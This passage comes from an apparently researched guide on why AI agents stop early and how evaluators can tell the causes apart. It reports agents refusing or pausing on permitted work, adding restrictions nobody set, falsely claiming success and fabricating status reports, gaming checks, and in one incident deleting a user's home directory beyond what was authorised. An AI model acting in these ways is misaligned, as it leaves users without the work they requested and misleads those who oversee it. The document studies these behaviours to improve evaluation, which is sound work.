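Models' estimates of their token use are also unreliable. Igbinedion and colleagues found that models overestimated their token use by about 24% when they had complained of limits and underestimated it by 19% when they hadn't. But the researchers asked for these estimates after each attempt, so the models may have misjudged their use only after deciding to quit. *BAGEN* (2026) reports that agents are persistently optimistic when they have to predict their spending.

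### Pressure to be quick and brief

Long runs cost money and keep users waiting, which gives developers a reason to favour short ones, both in product settings and in training.

The best-documented case is Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on March 4, 2026 the company lowered the product's default effort setting, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

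Anthropic traced the complaints to two other changes. From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made it forgetful. From April 16 to 20, the system prompt told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from that prompt change. Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems users reported. The same models were unaffected when developers used them through Anthropic's API.

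Anthropic's account concerns quality in general and does not mention early stopping. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, made that link after analysing more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions. The sessions used a stop hook, a script that runs when the agent tries to stop. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that the hook caught no violations in early March and then about ten a day. The violations included giving up early and asking for unnecessary permission. Laurenzo blamed a February change that hid the model's reasoning, but Anthropic replied that the change affected only the display. The timing of the violations fits the lower effort setting better, but this is only a correlation, and the count also depends on when the team started using the hook.

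Training could build a similar preference into the model itself. Kimi K3's developers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns more reward, and penalised overly long runs. Devoto and colleagues suggest this may be why Kimi compacts so early, though they did not test it.

A small experiment shows how sensitive stopping can be to the reward. Singh, in *Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford course report, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with a stated time budget. Before training, the model took longer when it had longer (correlation 0.79), but it solved only 15% of the puzzles. Rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy to 55% and wiped out the correlation. The model overspent instead of stopping early, and on 42% of puzzles it never gave an answer. Singh then added a bonus for punctuality:

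reward = c + λf

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 for an answer within the budget and shrinks as the answer gets later. With λ at 0.15, the model ignored the budget and solved 50% of the puzzles. With λ at 0.30, it kept closely to the budget (correlation 0.90) but solved only 17%. Singh found no setting that combined the higher solve rate with close adherence to the budget. The test used short puzzles and a small model, so it is weak evidence about agents, but it suggests that rewarding correctness alone would not produce early stopping.

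### Trying less as problems get harder

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes. Accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less as they approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. Many readers took this as evidence that the models could not really reason.

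Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the full list of moves would be too long, but they could write a program to print the moves when Lawsen asked for one. On this view, the models could solve the puzzle but declined to type out every move. The reply doesn't explain all of Apple's results, however. Length can't explain why one model could complete a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves.

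Igbinedion and colleagues found evidence for both sides. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, two of the models Apple had used, gave up on nearly all the hardest Hanoi puzzles and mostly cited their limits, which is consistent with Lawsen's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually made a real attempt but got it wrong. Retraining restored GPT-OSS-20B's effort, but it still failed puzzles on which it wrote up to 38,000 tokens.

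Some current agents may still do less when the job gets bigger. SkillHorizon's largest tasks are about 16 times the size of its smallest. If the allowance of tool calls grows in proportion, the calls in a typical failed final answer, in units of the smallest allowance, come to:

Gemini 3.8 Flash: 0.82 on the smallest tasks, 0.039 × 16 ≈ 0.6 on the largest

GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.91 on the smallest tasks, 0.461 × 16 ≈ 7.4 on the largest

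Gemini's effort seems to have fallen in absolute terms, as in Apple's experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol worked about eight times as hard on the largest tasks, but that was still too little. The proportions are rough because SkillHorizon measures task size in tokens and allowances in tool calls.

### Telling the causes apart

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* studied estimates of elapsed time by copying each finished session, with its full history, and asking the copies different questions. An evaluator could similarly copy a run at the moment the agent stops and change one thing in each copy. Because the copies would share the same history, a difference in what the agents did next would point to the thing that changed.

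| Possible cause | Typical sign in the transcript | What to change | Basis of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing back to the user | A progress report that ends with a question or an offer | Explain that no user is available | Single transcripts and evaluators' impressions |
| Misjudging the size of the job | A confident claim of completion that covers part of the work | State how much work there is, without saying how to do it | Mostly developers' observations |
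| Believing nothing more can be done | "Impossible", or high praise for weak work | State, if true, that a solution exists or that the score can rise | Puzzle experiments and counts from logs |
| Expecting to run out of room | Talk of limits and a hurried summary | Enlarge the stated window, or hand off to a fresh agent | Developers' observations and one experiment with warnings |
| Misjudging time | Talk of hours spent or hours to come | Supply a clock | Experiments on estimates, none on stopping |
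| Pressure to be brief | Short work on every task, often from a particular date | Raise the effort setting, or change the harness | A company's account, one user's logs and a small experiment |
| Trying less on harder problems | Less work on larger versions of the same task | Run the task in several sizes, from the start | Puzzle experiments with disputed interpretations |

Almost any new message also signals to the agent that someone wants more work, which could restart it no matter why it stopped. The evaluator therefore needs a control copy that gets only a neutral prompt to continue. The evaluator also needs several copies of each kind, because the same agent can act differently from the same starting point. If the control copies go straight back to work and finish, they already had the information and ability they needed. That would rule out most of the causes in the table and leave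 the chat habit or a low default level of effort as the most likely ones.

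## Telling the agent what finished means and how much effort to spend

When an agent goes straight back to work after a neutral prompt to continue, a clearer instruction at the start might have prevented the stop. Rewriting the instruction is usually the easiest fix to try because it doesn't require changing the harness. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish wording for this purpose, but their advice has changed direction several times, and most of the gains they report come from changing several things at once.

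### Turning a vague task into a clear one

A complete instruction describes the deliverable, gives success criteria that the agent can observe, and states when to stop. It also tells the agent what resources it has, how much of them the job should take, and what to do when it gets stuck. Suppose a software company tells an agent:

> Update our help pages for version 3.

The agent could fix one page, or list the pages that need fixing, and fairly claim to have followed this instruction. The company can start by naming the deliverable:

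> Edit the 60 help pages in the docs folder so that they are correct for version 3. Hand over the edited files and a table with one row for each page.

The choice of verb matters because Claude, when asked to suggest changes, sometimes only offers suggestions even if the user wanted it to make them, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*. Stating the number of pages also helps, because an agent told there are 60 is less likely to treat the first ten as the whole job. If nobody knows the number, the instruction can ask the agent to count them first. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends a "completeness contract", under which the agent works out the expected scope where it can, tracks each item and confirms that it has covered them all.

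Next come the success criteria:

> A page is correct when every command on it runs without an error in the version 3 test installation and every link opens.

The agent can run these checks itself. It could judge "accurate and helpful" only by opinion, and agents tend to be lenient about their own work. But even a good check leaves gaps. Here the agent could pass by deleting every command that fails, so the company should add another line:

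> Do not remove an instruction unless version 3 no longer has the feature it describes.

Anthropic gives similar advice for programming tasks, where it recommends telling Claude that tests verify a solution but do not define it.

The stopping condition should rule out stopping too late as well as too early:

> Finish when the table marks every page as correct or blocked. Do not rewrite pages that already pass.

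A program can check this condition by reading the table. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* contains a similar rule for agents that keep a to-do list. The agent must not end its turn while any item is open, but it may cancel or defer an item if it gives a reason.

The resources need two figures:

> You may use up to 2,000 tool calls. We expect the job to take 600 to 1,000. Using fewer is fine if every page passes.

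The expected range is there because some agents treat a limit as a target. The range should come from a pilot run, since a bad guess could lead the agent to do too little or too much work.

Finally, the agent needs to know what to do when it gets stuck:

> If a command fails, check the release notes and try at least one other fix. If the page still fails, mark it as blocked, write down what is missing and go on to the next page. Nobody can answer questions during this job, so make reasonable assumptions that are easy to undo, and record them in the table.

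Without these lines, an agent that can't fix page 12 might abandon the other 48 or mark page 12 as correct. OpenAI's completeness contract for GPT-5.4 also lets the agent mark an item as blocked, as long as it states exactly what is missing.

The finished instruction leaves the agent to decide how to find errors and in what order to work. Evaluators should be careful about adding those details, because a test no longer measures whether the model can find the route itself if the prompt contains a complete route, as in the *BABA-Bench* experiment.

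### Encouragement, definitions and facts

Instructions meant to prevent early stopping fall into three kinds, which address different causes.

| Kind of instruction | Example | Cause it might address | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhortation | "Keep going until the task is complete." | A low default level of effort | The agent works past the point of usefulness, or has no acceptable way to report that it is stuck |
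| Definition of done | "Every page is marked correct or blocked." | Misjudging the size of the job | The agent satisfies a badly chosen criterion |
| Information about what is achievable | "A fix exists, and the files you need are in this folder." | Believing that nothing more can be done | The statement is false |

Exhortation gives the agent no new facts about the task. If an agent thinks 49 lines are the whole file, telling it to finish the job changes nothing, because it believes it has finished. The other two kinds of instruction can correct this mistake, but only if someone knows the relevant facts and writes them down.

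Published prompts often mix all three. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* includes the prompt behind the model's best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. The prompt tells the agent to keep going until it has solved the problem, warns that hidden tests must also pass, and states that the agent can solve the problem without the internet. That last statement is reasonable on a benchmark of bugs that people have already fixed, but it might be untrue in a company's own code. An agent that relied on the statement there could spend its whole budget looking for a fix that doesn't exist.

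### How OpenAI's advice changed

In April 2025, OpenAI recommended putting three reminders in every agent prompt for GPT-4.1. The first told the model to continue until it had completely resolved the user's request, the second told it to use its tools instead of guessing, and an optional third told it to plan before each tool call. OpenAI reported that the three together raised its internal SWE-bench Verified score "by close to 20%" and made the model behave less like a chatbot.

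OpenAI doesn't specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a relative gain of 20%. Its agent solved 55% of the problems. If that is the score with the reminders, the score without them was about 35% for a gain of 20 percentage points, or about 46% for a relative gain (55 / 1.2).

The figure also doesn't show how much the persistence reminder contributed. OpenAI reports a gain of 4% from explicit planning, but subtracting 4 from 20 would still leave the effect of the tool reminder mixed in. There are two reasonable ways to isolate persistence, where S is the score with the reminders in brackets:

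gain on its own = S(persistence) − S(none)

gain alongside the others = S(all three) − S(tools and planning)

These can differ. For example, an agent that keeps going but guesses at file contents may gain little from the extra steps. OpenAI published neither figure.

OpenAI's guide explained how to increase or decrease GPT-5's "agentic eagerness", according to The Decoder's *Prompting GPT-5 for agentic workflows and advanced coding applications*. To reduce it, developers could lower the reasoning effort setting, give clear criteria for searches or limit the agent to as few as two tool calls. They could increase it by raising the setting and adding persistence instructions, with clear stopping points and a distinction between safe and risky actions. If a developer reuses a two-call limit from a chat product in a long evaluation, the agent will stop early because it is following instructions.

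OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* also warned against firm wording such as "Be THOROUGH", because GPT-5 was already thorough by default and might overdo its search for context. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1, by contrast, could be too concise and might end long tasks before reaching a complete solution. It called this behaviour "promptable" and supplied a prompt telling the model to carry changes through to implementation and testing, but gave no figure for the prompt's effect.

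OpenAI published more specific rules for GPT-5.4. Its tool persistence rules require the agent to keep calling tools until it has completed the task and verified the result, to change strategy when a search returns nothing, and not to stop while another call is likely to make a material difference. OpenAI advised developers to add these rules, the completeness contract and a final verification step before raising the reasoning effort setting. This order makes sense for an agent that stops because it has misjudged the scope of the task, since more reasoning won't necessarily correct that mistake.

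The advice then turned towards shorter prompts. In *Using GPT-5.5*, OpenAI told developers to start afresh with the smallest prompt that worked, describe the outcome and success criteria, and let the model choose how to get there. OpenAI thought older prompts specified too much of the process because earlier models had needed more help. It still wanted explicit stopping conditions, but some of its examples were meant to make the model stop sooner. One tells the model to gather only enough evidence for a correct answer and then stop. That suits a quick factual question, but it could make the model stop too early on a task that requires an exhaustive search.

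OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reported that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and cut total tokens by 41–66% in a sample of internal tests of coding agents. OpenAI described these figures as directional and dependent on the workload. Vaughan (2026), in *Outcome-First Prompting*, treated the findings as a reversal of years of accumulated practice and warned developers that older, longer instruction files were degrading their results. That overstates the evidence, partly because OpenAI had already recommended shorter prompts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's advice also covered repeated instructions, examples and tool descriptions together, so the figures don't show that a single clear sentence about persistence does any harm.

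Persistence instructions became prominent again with GPT-6. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question instead of making an assumption, and it suggests a prompt telling the model not to settle for a partial solution to save time, effort or tokens. The current guide, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, has similar advice because GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait when the user's intent is unclear. It recommends stating the desired outcome and which decisions need the user, letting the model make reversible assumptions, and having it check every part of the request before it finishes. It adds that a higher effort setting can help the model persist through those final checks.

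The shifts seem to be corrections for particular models rather than steady progress towards one best prompt. GPT-5 tended to gather too much context, GPT-5.1 could finish too soon, and GPT-6 Astra asked more questions. Someone testing an older model should therefore start from the guide for that model.

### Anthropic's advice for Claude

On complex jobs that run without supervision, Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes describes its next step instead of taking it, or asks permission for something the user has already requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers two additions to the system prompt. The first tells the model that it is operating autonomously and that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. It also tells the model to check its last paragraph before stopping and, if that paragraph contains a plan or a promise of further work, to do the work immediately. The second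 tells the model to deliver what the user requested, without narrowing or widening the scope, and to complete everything else if one part is blocked.

Anthropic found that the first addition produces most of the effect on its own, and that much of the effect comes from its opening sentence, about the absent user. That sentence describes the situation without urging the model to try harder. If Anthropic is right, this supports the idea that some early stops come from a habit of handing work back to a user. But the company gives no figures, and it warns that the addition can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests.

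Anthropic also recommends using facts to keep models from stopping early over context limits. *Claude 4 best practices* advised telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the harness would compact its context automatically, so it didn't need to stop early. This instruction is suitable only if the harness does compact context automatically. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* describes the problem as occasional in that later model and suggests telling it that it has ample context left.

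A definition of done should also cover what the agent reports. Anthropic recommends telling Claude Fable 5 to check each claim of progress against a tool result from the same session. In the company's tests, this instruction "nearly eliminated" fabricated status reports, even on tasks meant to provoke them. It makes an unfinished job easier to notice, though it doesn't make the agent do more work.

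Like OpenAI, Anthropic has been removing instructions. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that Anthropic cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that much of the old prompt was unnecessary for those tests, but the part that remained may still have contained whatever kept the models from stopping early.

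### Testing one instruction at a time

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures all come from the companies themselves, and none measures the separate effect of urging the agent to continue, defining "done" or telling the agent what is achievable. Some independent experiments changed a single element of the prompt, though for other purposes. Devoto and colleagues removed the 85% threshold for compacting, and *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* compared two stated budgets. In both cases, a number in the prompt had a large effect on when the agents acted, but this does not show whether such a number improves their work.

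An evaluator can test the three kinds by including or omitting each one, which gives 2³ = 8 versions of the prompt. Comparing all eight measures the effect of each kind alone and in combination. A smaller design uses four versions, the plain task and the plain task with one addition at a time, but it can't show whether the additions work better together. The evaluator should run each version on the same tasks several times.

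To compare the four prompt versions, the evaluator should record completion, unused allowance and false claims of success as well as the score, since a persistence prompt achieves little if it only adds tool calls. A fifth version with neutral text of similar length would help separate the effect of the added content from the effect of a longer prompt. The results would apply to the model and harness tested, and might not carry over to the next release.

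### When instructions backfire

Agents often receive conflicting instructions because several people write them. Suppose a project's AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, requires approval before the agent edits more than five files. The help-page task requires 60 edits. If the agent stops after five, it may be following a rule that the person who wrote the task has never read.

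OpenAI warned that GPT-5 could struggle with vague or conflicting rules in these files. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions more closely but is also more sensitive to such rules, and OpenAI notes that an unclear or conflicting one may make it pause early. The company suggests having the model name the file and quote the rule that made it pause. The evaluator can then check that rule. OpenAI also found that repeating "ask first" could make GPT-5.6 seek approval for safe actions the user already expected.

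Early stopping can come from the application rather than the prompt's wording. In long GPT-5.4 sessions, the application has to preserve a label that distinguishes progress notes from final answers. If it drops the label, according to OpenAI, a progress note can be mistaken for the final answer. The evaluator should rule this out before rewriting the prompt.

Wording that helps one model can also hurt another. Anthropic advises removing instructions to verify work when moving to Claude Opus 5, because the model already checks its work well and may check too much if told to. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* warns that instructions added to make up for older models' weaknesses can make newer models perform worse and raise costs. Smaller models may need more detailed instructions. OpenAI recommends longer, more explicit prompts for GPT-5.4 mini, with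 numbered steps and decision rules, and advises against relying on "you MUST" alone.

This makes it hard to compare models fairly. A single shared prompt may favour the model it was written for, while separate prompts may favour whichever model got the most tuning. One reasonable approach is to report results with both a short shared prompt and prompts tuned to each model, putting the same amount of work into tuning for each.

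People can also mistake length for effort, but a long final message may describe very little work. Anthropic found that changing Claude Opus 5's effort setting did not reliably change the length of its visible response. More files don't necessarily mean better work either. When Anthropic told Claude Fable 5.1 to leave out unrequested additions, extra code and committed tests fell substantially, with no measurable change in task success.

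Longer reasoning has the same limitation. OpenAI warns that higher effort can lead GPT-5.5 to overthink, search unnecessarily or produce worse results when the stopping criteria are weak. Limiting how much an agent writes is also risky, as Anthropic found with Claude Code's word limits. The GPT-5.4 guide has separate rules for keeping status updates short and making the work exhaustive. For the help pages, the company could limit the final summary to 100 words and still require a result for each of the table's 60 rows.

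## Handling requests for confirmation

Some agents stop to ask for confirmation even when their instructions are clear. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a step and wait, and METR has seen GPT-5 address a user who wasn't there. In an unattended evaluation, asking for confirmation can end the run.

If an evaluator switches off the submit tool in AISI's basic agent, for example, the run ends by default as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call. The scorer then checks only whether the tests pass or the total is right, so an agent that has done nine-tenths of the work and asks "Shall I save the file?" can get the same zero as an agent that did nothing.

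### Which questions are necessary

Whether that zero is fair depends on the question. A question is necessary when the agent lacks a fact or a permission that it can't get on its own. For example, an agent told to email a report to "the client" may find three clients on file and no sign of which one the user meant. Other questions, such as whether to name the file "report" or "summary", are avoidable because the agent could make a reasonable assumption. A closing offer, such as "Would you like me to run the tests as well?", comes when the agent treats the task as finished. If the task included running the tests, the agent has stopped too early. Otherwise the offer is harmless, and the scorer should judge the work as it stands.

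Evaluators can test whether a missing fact matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents handled reasonably well, then ran agents on the incomplete versions several times. They call a gap outcome-critical if every run fails, divergent if some runs succeed but the outcomes vary, and benign if agents reliably infer what is missing. A question about a benign gap is avoidable. The labels depend on the agents tested, since a better agent might find a fact that these agents missed.

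Permission needs separate treatment because an agent can have all the facts it needs and still lack authority to act. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark of how well personal agents remember users' preferences, counts a pause as a request for approval only if the agent names a specific action and the log shows that it stopped before taking it. "Shall I continue?" doesn't count because it doesn't name a specific action.

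### How often agents ask, and when

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%.

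Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify vague requests (13%), ask for missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%). An agent working alone could probably settle many of the choices between approaches, but it can't supply missing credentials itself. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

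These sessions had a user who could reply, which probably affected how often Claude asked. Pu and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 300 runs of incomplete tasks. The agent asked 186 questions with the original prompt, 266 when told the user was waiting to answer, and 124 when told the user was very busy. Access to a user raised the average pass rate on task checkpoints by 23.3 percentage points with the original prompt but only 16.7 with the "busy" prompt, so some of the questions the agent no longer asked were useful.

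A model's recommendations are also a poor guide to how often it will pause. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) showed ten models a proposed action and had them choose whether to act, ask permission, request a missing fact or refuse. When the models then had to carry out the same tasks with tools, all ten asked less often. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask permission in 47.5% of its judgements but ended only 4.2% of its tool-using runs with a question. The two settings differ in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

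An answer can also come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, withheld information and then supplied it at fixed points during a run. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents that never received the missing information had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Supplying it 10% of the way through raised this to 78%, but supplying it 70% of the way through gave no benefit (39%). Information about inputs, such as which file to use, still helped slightly until about halfway through.

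In 300 sessions of office tasks, Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the timing results carry over to these tasks, most questions about goals came too late to help much.

### Restrictions the agent adds

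Some agents wait for approval or information that nobody required. In *OptionWorld*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds. Each lasted 60 days and contained 24 problems for the assistant to notice and deal with in time. The assistant could see rules setting out what it could do and whose approval it needed. Of the 1,936 failures the researchers classified, 18.9% came mainly from a restriction the agent had imposed on itself. The share ranged from 2.4% for Astra to 29.8% for Qwen, although Astra ran in a different harness, which may explain part of the gap.

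In one run, Qwen's request for a rent review was rejected because its evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing, although there was no mention of one in the rejection, and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". Five days later it was still waiting for that entry. In other cases, agents treated a ban on making commitments as a ban on asking questions.

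Zhang and colleagues tested whether correcting a false restriction would restart the work. At one point in each of six worlds, they gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade contact with another party, and they ran each case ten times. Qwen made a permitted inquiry in 5 of 60 trials with the original note, 8 of 60 with a reworded note that kept the same meaning, and all 60 with a corrected note that distinguished inquiries from commitments. In 360 control trials with a genuine ban, it never tried to make contact.

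A precise statement of what is allowed can therefore remove a false restriction while leaving a real one in force. But the researchers planted the false note, so the result may not hold for restrictions that agents invent. They measured inquiries, not finished tasks. Pochampally also found that when a written policy settled whether to act or ask, three models chose correctly 97–100% of the time.

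### What to do when the agent asks

Suppose an agent is writing a quarterly sales report and asks whether the user means calendar or fiscal quarters. The evaluator has to decide in advance how to handle such questions, and that choice affects what the score measures.

Stating at the start that no user is present corrects the agent's false assumption that someone can reply, and the score then reflects how the agent performs when it has been told it is working alone. The statement doesn't specify which quarters to use. If the files don't either, a failure mostly reflects a gap in the task. The score is also a weaker guide to how the agent would behave in a product where a user can answer.

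The evaluator can also allow assumptions as long as the agent records them. OpenAI's sample instruction for GPT-5 tells the model to make the most reasonable assumption, proceed and document it for the user. OpenAI's reason is that the model can always adjust later, which isn't true of a sent email or a deleted file. If assumptions are allowed, the scorer has to accept a report based on either kind of quarter, or the result will partly measure luck. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) criticise ordinary benchmarks for this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, because an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores the same as one that would have asked.

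A neutral automatic reply, such as AISI's default message, sends the agent back to work without revealing anything about the quarters, so the score still reflects what the agent could find out or guess. OpenHands' *Evaluation Harness* documents a less neutral reply, from a harness OpenHands has since replaced. It tells coding agents never to ask for human help and, after repeated messages, how to give up. Both instructions could change when an agent stops, so evaluators should publish the exact wording of any automatic reply and how often the harness sent it.

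An agent that asks for permission may take even a neutral reply as consent, for example if it asks "May I delete the old database?" and is told "use your best judgement". A fixed "yes" is clearer but doesn't answer every question. When Pochampally replied to agents' questions with an automatic approval, the agents went ahead after 117 of 120 simple permission questions (97.5%), but after only 33.3% of questions about timing. Rerunning the same tasks with a fixed "no" would show how much of the score depends on the assumed consent.

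A simulated user, usually another language model that knows the missing facts, can answer the agent's question with, for example, "fiscal quarters, starting in April". Because these answers help with the task, the score measures the agent and the simulated user together. On Pu and colleagues' incomplete tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 47% without a user and 78% with one, compared with 100% on the complete versions. The help is fair when the question is necessary and a real user would know the answer, but less fair if the simulator adds "and leave out refunds" when the agent hadn't asked. To limit this, Pu and colleagues' simulator answers only questions about the deleted facts and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement.

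Comparisons with real people suggest that simulated users often make tasks too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and gave complete information up front, which inflated agents' success rates. Success rates also vary with the model that simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

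*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a better result, with only 4 incorrect replies from the simulated user among 312 reviewed manually. But a correct reply can still be more helpful than a real user's. The agent's score on one measure was also 39.2 when GPT-4.1 simulated the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. Standard checks may also miss a biased simulator. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of checks failed to detect a simulator that gave a selected agent more favourable feedback, even though this changed the agents' ranks.

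The remaining option is to score a good question as correct behaviour. Trinh and colleagues hid three to five "blockers" in each task, such as missing or contradictory requirements, and gave agents a tool for asking about them. Questions that didn't match a blocker got the reply "irrelevant question". They scored the questions as follows:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

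Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an agent asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers, it has 80% recall but 8% precision. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, so asking about everything earns a low score. The four models tested solved 86–91% of the database tasks with full information but 5–39% when they had to decide what to ask, a weakness that ordinary scores would not show.

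Agents often discover a gap only by working, so requiring all questions at the start wouldn't fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers when it could explore and 11% when it couldn't. This scoring method also needs a prepared list of blockers, and it penalizes sensible questions that the designers didn't anticipate. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a looser rubric for autonomy, which doesn't penalize essential questions and lowers the rating only when the user has to steer the agent unnecessarily.

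### When pausing is right

In July 2026, a user told a Codex agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, but a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *MasDrift*). OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. Asking the user to confirm the deletion first would have taken very little time or effort.

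*MasDrift* tests whether agents stay within what the user has authorised. In its 600 office tasks, the user asks for preparatory work, such as drafting a batch of payments, and explicitly reserves other actions, such as issuing the payments, for their own approval. Of the reserved actions, 99.0% are irreversible. An agent that drafts the payments and then stops has done the task correctly.

Agents needn't pause often to confirm irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from its API were irreversible. Keeping requests rare also makes people more likely to read them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts.

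Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask when the expected value of the information exceeds the cost of getting it. For a risky action, a rough version is:

ask if p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and c is the loss from asking. One instruction in *DelegationBench* is "Clean up generated files in my Downloads folder." An agent given this instruction might find 40 thumbnails, have only a tool that deletes files permanently, ask for permission and stop.

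On a real computer, the thumbnails might be the user's only copies. If there is a 2% chance that they matter and replacing them would cost £300, the expected loss is £6. Answering the question might take £1 worth of the user's time, so the agent is right to ask. If the tool moved files to the Trash instead, restoring them might take £5 worth of the user's time. The expected loss would then be 10p, so the agent should go ahead.

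Now suppose the same folder is in a sandbox, an isolated copy that the harness discards after the run. The instruction authorises permanent deletion and states that no user is available. A mistaken deletion would do no harm, but pausing to ask would now fail the whole task because all 40 files would still be there when the run is scored.

This depends on the agent knowing about the authorisation. If only the evaluator knows that the files are disposable, the agent has the same information it would have on a real computer, and the test penalises it for asking for confirmation, as a user would want it to. The evaluator should either add the authorisation to the instruction or score the request for confirmation as correct.

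## Checking a claim of completion and sending the agent back to work

Unlike a pause to ask a question, a false report of success hides the fact that the work is unfinished. If the harness accepts the report without checking it, the run ends there. The harness can instead check the work each time the agent tries to stop, and send the agent back if something is missing.

### How often agents report unfinished work as done

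Advani (2026) looked for false claims of success in 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated customers (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*). A program scores each run by comparing the final state of the records with the required state, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent falsely claimed in its last message that something had happened, such as a refund. In another 44%, the agent admitted it couldn't finish, handed over to a person or asked a question. The rest were unclear. Advani sorted the messages by searching for set phrases, and the results matched human labels on 91.5% of a sample of 200.

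False claims made up 45% of failures on airline tasks and about 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the result, though Advani had only one such domain, with 15 cases. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

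On AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the figure was 75.8%. It comes from older models such as GPT-4o, and only from failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work. All these percentages are shares of failed runs, so they are higher than the rate a typical user would see. Across all the τ²-bench runs, including the successful ones, about one in sixteen ended in a false claim.

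Some harnesses prompt the agent for progress reports during the run and use them to decide whether to continue. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and Wu tested whether such reports are accurate. They told agents on τ²-bench to end every message to the customer with a tag for the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They then compared each tag with the state of the simulated environment.

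GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right tag at no more than 11.5% of the checkpoints partway through a task. Most wrong tags named an earlier stage, which would still keep the agent working. But for the five models that did worst at these checkpoints, 10–18% of the wrong tags there marked the task as complete. Newer models made the opposite mistake of tagging finished work as unfinished. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and (ignoring a formatting fault) GPT-6 Astra were right at 74–100% of the checkpoints partway through, but at only 48–64% once the work was complete. A harness that relied on their tags would often send a finished agent back to work.

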